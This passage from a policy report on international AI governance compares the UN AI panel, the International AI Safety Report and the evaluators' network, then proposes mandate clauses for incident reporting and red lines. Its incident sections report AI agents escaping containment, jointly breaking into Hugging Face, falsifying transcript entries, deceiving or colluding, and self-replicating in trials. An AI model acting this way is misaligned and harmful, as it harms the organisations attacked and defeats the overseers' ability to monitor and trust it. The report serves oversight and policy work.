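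The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the place to do it, then asked, "will its Member States move?"

The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, when the Panel's first full assessment is due, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The co-chairs must then consult governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first promised both the Panel and the Dialogue. During that review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, states may also decide whether the two should continue. The Panel's independence from governments is therefore limited,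 because they can end its mandate.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and chose Bengio to lead it. An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

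*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the interim version was produced. A varied group of specialists summarised published research, and representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts. The chair had full editorial control, but the representatives could record dissent. Ireland's representative, for example, found the general tone "excessively negative". The writers accepted some papers that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals can review its research, but they could not use secret government or company data.

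The latest edition, from February 2026, is 220 pages long and has contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the year before, when some frontier models showed early signs of deception and cheating. The edition also emphasises that AI's growing scientific ability has increased the threat of new biological weapons. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because a yearly report dates quickly.

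Another group of scientists meets in Singapore to address a different question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) sets out which safety problems researchers should work on first.

### The evaluators' network

The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are responsible for testing AI systems. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

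The network's early joint tests mainly compared methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. The second examined whether two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The third, in 2025, tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. This preparatory work is slow, but governments cannot agree that a model has crossed a capability threshold if their laboratories measure the same model differently.

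Tests of unreleased models have depended on agreements between companies and particular institutes. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kenya's government belonged to the same network as these institutes but had no comparable access.

The network dropped "safety" from its name when it adopted its present one in December 2025. Two leading members had already done the same. Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The American center still evaluates frontier models. Measurement is probably an easier common purpose for governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is.

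### How the three compare

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Evaluators' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Britain chose the chair; participating governments and organisations name advisers | Each member staffs its own institute |
| Can they test models? | No | No | Yes, if the weights are public or the developer gives access |
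| How often do they report? | Every year, with briefs in between | About every year, with occasional updates | No fixed schedule |
| May they recommend policy? | No, but they may describe options | No | Not as a network; institutes advise their own governments |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No | No, except where national or EU law gives an institute power |

The last row shows the biggest difference from the WHO. The UN Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no government has to respond. States may ignore the WHO's emergency advice too, but they must give reasons if they turn travellers away contrary to that advice.

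The table also shows that the institutes can examine models but represent few countries, while the Panel has a mandate from the whole UN but depends on what others publish. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the two, so that a wider range of countries helps decide what the institutes measure and how. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 member organisations.

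### One assessment or two?

Before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do the whole job. An assessment that includes every country is more widely accepted but slower. One with a broad scope interests countries that care more about access to AI than about its dangers, but it leaves less room for difficult technical questions. Peer-reviewed research is reliable, but the newest facts about frontier models are often company secrets.

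They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one over several years with help from governments, covering both the benefits and the risks of AI. It would be modelled on the reports of the IPCC, the climate panel, where government representatives approve the summary line by line. That process takes five to seven years, but officials who have argued over each sentence find it harder to disown the result. Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and an organisation other than the UN would host it.

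Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host. They rated the institutes' network strong at withstanding political disputes but weak on inclusiveness. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had the best record of producing such reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was inclusive and independent but short of secure funding.

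In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to reconcile science and politics within one UN body. Trager was also a core contributor to the earlier paper. Under this Oxford proposal, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states, which would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. Four working groups would report twice a year, and the committee would combine their findings in an annual report.

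The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds vote. An outvoted government could add a dissenting footnote but could not block publication. This would avoid the IPCC's need for consensus, although a large enough group of states could still rewrite an unwelcome finding.

The UN chose neither plan, settling on a single tier of 40 experts with no council of states. An early draft of the resolution had proposed two tiers, with 40 advisers elected by the Assembly and a separate committee of 20 experts. The final design most resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists write reports that governments may review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model would work less well for AI, which changes faster than radiation science and involves much larger economic and security interests.

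*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, explains this outcome. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to influence it. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the negotiators settled for a vague text that did not specify how the Panel would set its rules of procedure.

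Oweke argues that such a body needs both scientific freedom and the attention of governments, and declines if it loses either. Keeping governments out still leaves other influences, since four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. States had also wanted several UN agencies to support the Panel, rather than the UN's digital office. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content.

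### What the first year bears out

The prediction about company data has held up best. Pouget and colleagues expected commercial interests to influence what developers shared, and the Panel's July report describes this dependence on developers. Its September brief could go into detail because two companies had disclosed an incident and METR had investigated it. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, the Panel would have had no power to find out.

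They also feared that a UN process would be too slow and too broad to give advanced AI enough attention. The Panel published within four months of its first meeting, but largely because it lacked the government negotiations that they had recommended for the UN. Its preliminary report was broad, covering farming and schools as well as frontier risks. Its later brief on loss of control examined a single frontier risk in depth, so the Panel can do focused work when it chooses a narrow subject.

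The warning that a scientist-led UN panel would gain less political support looks partly right. The United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, objected to the Panel from the start. A council of states might not have changed that, since the United States also left the WHO, where it had a vote.

The Oxford authors expected government involvement to increase a report's effect on policy. The independent September brief appeared on the same day that 22 countries adopted the declaration led by Finland and Norway. The brief probably did little to cause the adoption, because diplomats must have prepared most of the declaration beforehand.

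Oweke's concern about procedure has become more pressing. He had warned that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel issued its first brief as an "advance unedited version". Tucker and colleagues later criticised the Panel's opacity. Published rules on choosing subjects, outside review and members' conflicts of interest would address much of this criticism without giving governments control of the findings.

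Two assessments now exist, but scientists control both, and Bengio has led both. Pouget and colleagues suggested shared experts as one link between the two, and the Panel's July report cites the 2026 Safety Report. This saves effort, but it makes their agreement weaker confirmation than if separate people had written them. Nobody produces the other half of the 2024 plan, an assessment that governments have negotiated and would find awkward to ignore.

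### The functions nobody performs

Demand for a stronger body grew in autumn 2026. dpa-AFX reported that Guterres drew attention to a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

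Compared with what the Panel, the Safety Report and the network already do, the missing functions are these:

- No worldwide body can require a developer to submit a model for testing or to open its records.
- No worldwide body has a right to receive reports of serious incidents, although some databases collect them and EU law imposes reporting duties.
- No official can declare an international AI emergency, and no agreed test defines one.
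- Developers set their own capability thresholds, and nobody has the job of convening governments when a model crosses one.
- No international inspectors check whether companies or states keep their promises about frontier AI, and no international body can penalise those that break them.
- No government has to act on an international assessment, or explain why it has not.

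## What would its mandate for assessment and warning have to contain?

To assess threats and raise alarms, the proposed body's mandate would need clauses specifying which dangers it covers, which incidents developers must report, what evidence its assessors may see, who issues warnings and what information it publishes. Two texts from autumn 2026 supply parts of these clauses: an open letter from scientists and the Paris Call, a declaration by governments and companies.

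### The October letter and the Paris Call

The letter appeared on 13 October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments at several companies. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, 463 experts from 34 countries signed it. They recommended that anyone developing, deploying or testing AI models capable of cyberattacks immediately adopt strong containment and at first keep these models off the internet. They also called for an international body to set standards for connecting such models more safely. Developers would have to report every containment failure to this body, and the public would eventually learn of them.

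The Paris Call followed on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in person and online. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society organisations were AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

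ABC Color reports that they promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the work of the evaluators' network, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for this. Under these commitments, developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and will install ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

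The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but their countries did not sign either, and the European Union sent no official representative. Macron therefore overstated the support when he said he had secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted by NDTV (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

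### Which threats it covers

Under the Paris Call, evaluators would focus particularly on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The October letter covers only failures to contain models that can carry out cyberattacks. The Paris list is a better basis for a mandate because a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus without escaping containment.

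Like the IHR, an AI mandate should cover events regardless of their cause, because experts disagree about what causes AI incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to Report. The signatories partly agree with him. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If the mandate covered only misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developer did not intend), a company could avoid reporting an escape by blaming it on poor security. A clause covering any unauthorised access by an AI system, whatever the cause, would close that gap.

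The WHO's rules are less useful for deciding which models the mandate should cover. A disease becomes a concern to the WHO when people catch it, but an AI model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes that summer's break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. A mandate that began at release would not have covered that model. The body would have to cover models from the start of training, so it would need to know they exist. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* had already proposed an international body that would make sure states register models and set tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response.

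An AI body would need permission to monitor trends, because some dangers grow without any incident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the risks from AI systems that speed up AI research at Anthropic. Faster research would bring other risks closer too. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A registry of incidents would contain nothing about this. The WHO similarly tracks changes in influenza viruses all year, whether or not there is an outbreak.

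### What developers must report

Under the IHR, governments report outbreaks, since their hospitals and laboratories usually detect them first. With frontier AI, the developer is often the first to know of a threat and may be the only one. The duty to report should therefore fall on developers, which could notify their own government and the international body at the same time so that no government could quietly withhold a report. States would have to put this duty into national law, because treaties rarely bind companies directly.

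Infected travellers can reveal a hidden outbreak, but many AI incidents leave no such trace. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the gap, and the public learned of it from Anthropic's own report in August 2026.

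Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

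A duty to report escapes would achieve little if no one had to look for them. The International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to detect public health threats as well as report them. An AI mandate could similarly require developers to keep complete records of what their agents do in tests and to search those records regularly for signs of escape.

### Four questions for the Hugging Face break-in

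The following test adapts the four questions in the WHO's flow chart to AI. As in the WHO's version, any two yes answers would require a report. The test is only an illustration, and no government or organisation has adopted it.

- Has the AI system caused serious harm, or gained the means to cause it?
- Did it do something that its developer had not expected or allowed?
- Could the harm spread to other organisations or countries, or recur with other developers' systems?
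- Do people outside the company need its information to protect themselves?

The last question replaces the WHO's question about travel and trade restrictions, which would be of little use with a model that is not for sale.

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test case because different people knew different parts of it at different times. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

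| When, and who knew what | Serious harm, or the means? | Unexpected? | Could it spread or recur? | Do outsiders need the information? | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules | No | Yes | Possibly | Not yet | Borderline |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal system | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if investigators know about the internet access | Unclear | Depends on what investigators know |
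| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Hugging Face |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI |

One could dispute the answers on harm. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* judged that the damage appeared limited. The agents had, however, gained extensive control over parts of both companies' systems and could have done much more harm. The words "or gained the means" cover this, and OpenAI would have had to report even without them, because the other three answers were yes.

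The question about spread needed the most adapting. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the event might not have met a test that counted only spread across borders, as the WHO's does. But the agents had also entered other services. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding, at the end of July, that they had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed autonomous hacking incidents of their own, which suggests a real risk of recurrence.

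The test would have required OpenAI to report within 24 hours of 20 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it would have more or less complied, but still too late. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay between the attack and telling the victim at roughly ten days. Because the deadline starts only when a company understands what has happened, it gives the company no reason to find out quickly.

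The late-May observation offered the best opportunity for a useful warning. By OpenAI's account, a team had seen the agents' messages and internet access, but the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know that the message board existed or grasp what it meant. Gomez and colleagues' list would require immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a system, but somebody must first recognise that this has happened. A better rule would start the reporting period when any employee sees one of a few easily recognised events, such as an agent reaching the internet against its instructions or entering another organisation's system. The first report could be a few sentences long. Under this rule, the body would receive many reports of trivial events and would need enough staff to sort them.

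Victims should be able to report as well. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but still could not tell whose AI agents were responsible. A laboratory anywhere in the world can sequence a virus and compare it with known strains, but investigators have no equally dependable way to trace an AI agent to its developer. If OpenAI had reported its internal escape in early July, a body that received both companies' reports might have connected them several days sooner.

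### What assessors may see

An AI assessor usually needs an invitation from the company, much as the WHO needs one from a government, and it sometimes needs a government's permission too. According to one report, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October 2026. An access clause would therefore have to bind the company's home state as well as the company.

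METR's work that autumn shows how much an outside assessment depends on the terms of access. In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that claim for METR from a single source, Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

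Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

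Outsiders with little access can thus form a view of what a model can do, because they can also test the versions on sale. They can say much less about whether the developer would catch a model misbehaving inside the company, because that evidence is in the developer's internal records. Limited access is a milder problem under the IHR, because other countries can learn a good deal about a pathogen from a single exported case. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also becomes outdated as models improve.

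More access can make assessors less reassured. METR's evaluators had some non-public material for their *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and they concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

OpenAI gave outside investigators much fuller access after the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI provided more data when they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and it excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into its own systems, and its plans for preventing a repeat.

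Unlike epidemiologists, the investigators also had to work with records that their subjects had tampered with. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was small in scale. The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had joined in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of access to the model for free.

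According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether agents deceived people or colluded with one another. It should also determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A mandate could require a short factual account first, followed by a full investigation.

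The body would need to choose the scope of either inquiry itself. Its assessors would need access to unreleased models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and to unredacted records that the developer had stored where its agents could not alter them. They would also need to interview employees in private. The confidential channels that governments promised in Paris would help, since an engineer may know which records to ask for.

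In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A legal right of access would resolve this objection, but a public body would still have to recruit from a small field in which many people know each other.

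Giving assessors access to a model carries risks, because they can have trouble containing it too. Anthropic mentions a separate incident that Britain's institute reported during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. The WHO's closest precedent is smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both. An AI body could likewise limit tests of the most dangerous models to a few secure sites and report any escapes from them under the same rules that apply to developers.

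### Who issues a warning

The Paris Call's signatories have agreed only to study an international mechanism, so nobody yet has the job of issuing warnings. An AI body could copy most of the WHO's procedure for declaring an emergency. Its head would decide whether to issue a warning, advised by a committee of independent experts. The developer and its government could present evidence but not block a warning. The developer's employees should not sit on the committee, even though the International Health Regulations provide for a member nominated by the affected state.

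The WHO allows 48 hours for consulting the affected government, which would be too long for some AI incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found usable credentials on 10 July and had extensive access to its systems by 12 July, so consultation alone could have lasted as long as that part of the attack.

The mandate could separate a technical alert from a formal declaration. A duty officer could alert companies that might be the next victims within hours, without convening a committee. The alert might describe the kind of activity to look for and leave out the developer's name. The head of the body would reserve the formal declaration for a danger that required governments to act together. The WHO's emergency committee had no such intermediate option when it first discussed COVID-19.

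A warning should also include recommended actions. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had searched for similar incidents and described the three it had found. Whether or not OpenAI's news prompted that search, the organization could use a formal warning to ask every frontier developer to do the same. Anthropic eventually found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Other customers of that partner would have wanted to know this quickly.

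The mandate should set a lower threshold for reports to the body than for public warnings. Developers should report an escape even if it seems minor, because the body may see a pattern that they cannot. But if the body issued a public warning about every escape, people would soon stop listening, and LeCun's criticism would become stronger.

The AI body would face its hardest decision when a developer refused it access. When a state refuses to cooperate, the WHO can tell other states what it knows, but the AI body would often know less because it would have no foreign hospitals or laboratories to consult. Its mandate should let it warn on incomplete evidence, state how confident it is, and announce that the developer has refused. Companies that depend on customers' trust would then have some reason to grant access.

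### What stays secret

Once the WHO stops treating a government's notification as confidential, it can usually publish the important facts, since doctors everywhere need to know a disease's symptoms and how it spreads. Publishing the comparable facts about an AI incident can be dangerous. For example, an exact account of how agents broke into a system would help others repeat the attack until someone fixed the flaw.

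Anthropic made a related argument for redacting details from METR's November review. METR had interviewed staff and seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged, "We redacted a lot". McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

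This is a reasonable argument against telling everyone, but a weak one against telling a public body with good security. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers could see those conclusions but had to take part of the reasoning on trust. An international body could have a second team check the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agreed.

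METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The proposed body should have at least that right, and should itself decide what to redact after hearing the company's objections. OpenAI let METR include at most thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report on the break-in, although METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred.

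METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Assessors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The October letter says that incidents should "eventually" become public, which leaves the timing open. Three days after admitting its part in the break-in, OpenAI promised more details but gave no timeline, as Fortune (2026) reported; it published its full technical report on 26 August. Computer security offers a better precedent for timing than the WHO does. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. The body could apply a similar limit to incident reports and extend it only while publication would still help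 an attacker.

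## Which red lines could it apply, and how would a crossing be measured?

Assessors with full access to a model could still disagree about whether to stop its developer, unless governments had decided in advance what to forbid. By December 2026, governments had agreed to rule out a few uses of AI but had set no limit on how capable a model may be.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A red line can forbid what people do with AI, what an AI system does by itself, or what it is able to do. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes people's harmful uses of AI from harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. Capabilities need their own category because a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

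A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons restricts how governments and their armed forces use AI, however good the AI is. To check compliance, inspectors would have to study the chain of command more than the model.

A ban on unauthorised self-replication is a rule about behaviour. A system breaks it by copying itself to another computer without permission, even if the copy does no damage. Developers can check for this in tests and in deployment logs.

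A ban on giving substantial help with a biological weapon can be written as a limit on what a model is able to do. A model then crosses the line as soon as it could give such help, even if its filters block every request. The rule is this strict because a thief who steals the model's weights can remove the filters.

Governments could forbid people to make biological weapons with AI, forbid AI systems to give instructions for making them, or forbid companies to build a model capable of giving those instructions. A ban on use may apply only once a criminal is already at work. A ban on the capability takes effect much earlier, but it may also deprive medicine of a useful tool, since much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines.

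### From the scientists' dialogues to the Global Call

An influential early list of candidates came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, has five lines:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people have expressly approved this and helped.
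- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

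The scientists said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross these lines. They could do so with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, produced at a later meeting in Venice, would require developers to convince their own country's authorities of this. In July 2025 Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of that month's World AI Conference.

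Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and unemployment. It adds that some systems have already behaved deceptively while people give them increasing autonomy. The signatories ask governments to build on existing rules and company promises, and to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

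More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Ressa and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had not signed at launch.

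The call names no specific lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* observed. The campaign's website offers ten examples without endorsing any of them. Six concern uses, such as nuclear command, mass surveillance and AI systems that pose as human. The other four are listed as behaviours: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off once they are out of control. This second group mixes behaviour with capability. The line on self-replication, for example, would ban any system *capable* of copying itself without permission, even if it had never done so.

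### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The campaign hoped that by the end of the year a UN resolution or a group of willing governments would open negotiations on a treaty. In early December, with less than four weeks left, governments had agreed on no general list of red lines. The narrower commitments that do exist nearly all concern uses:

| Agreement | What it rules out | Force |
|---|---|---|
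| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Adopted by 193 states, not binding |
| EU AI Act | Uses that the EU considers an unacceptable risk | Binding within the EU |
| US and Chinese leaders, November 2024 | AI control of nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nothing specific; promises a common framework for evaluating models | Voluntary |

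MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi Jinping made the nuclear promise publicly at a meeting with Joe Biden. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The same month, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

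Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories to the Paris Call, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six named in early press reports. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but the text sets no limit at which they would have to shut a model down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the Call has no means of enforcement. The September statement by Finland, Norway and others mentions capability thresholds but doesn't set any, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

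American opposition makes a wider agreement unlikely for now. In a speech to the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A day later, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Such a ban would be another rule about use, and it is probably the easiest line to agree on because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making these weapons by any means.

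### Vague, or already crossed?

Some people who worry about advanced AI criticised the Global Call soon after its launch. They thought a red line should be an event that everyone can recognise and that triggers drastic action, whereas the campaign's examples seemed to them like ordinary targets for regulation. One critic made up three more examples in the same form, including a ban on AI systems that communicate anything inaccurate, to show that a terrible rule could take the same form as a good one.

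The critics also argued that AI had already crossed several of the lines. Governments use it for mass surveillance, many chatbots pass for people, and models arguably already help with weapons of mass destruction. The line on self-replication has a similar problem. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models with public weights had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. These controlled experiments fell far short of a system that spreads across the internet and resists removal, but a ban on any system "capable of replicating" itself would cover both.

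Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser of the call, replied that the campaign had left out specific lines on purpose. Including one would probably have made the project fail, he said, and even the core team was unsure about the wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good. Negotiators would have to settle the details. Segerie accepted that lines on behaviour have a grey area, but denied that this was a reason to have none. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations may accept, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but what matters is that they chose a number and apply it. A treaty could likewise state the line in general terms and let a technical body set and update the exact measure.

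Segerie also pointed to thresholds that companies have written for themselves. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "critical" level of self-improvement if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI has said it would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This threshold is much clearer than most of the campaign's examples, and it seems possible to measure at least roughly, since METR has already estimated how much Anthropic's AI development has sped up.

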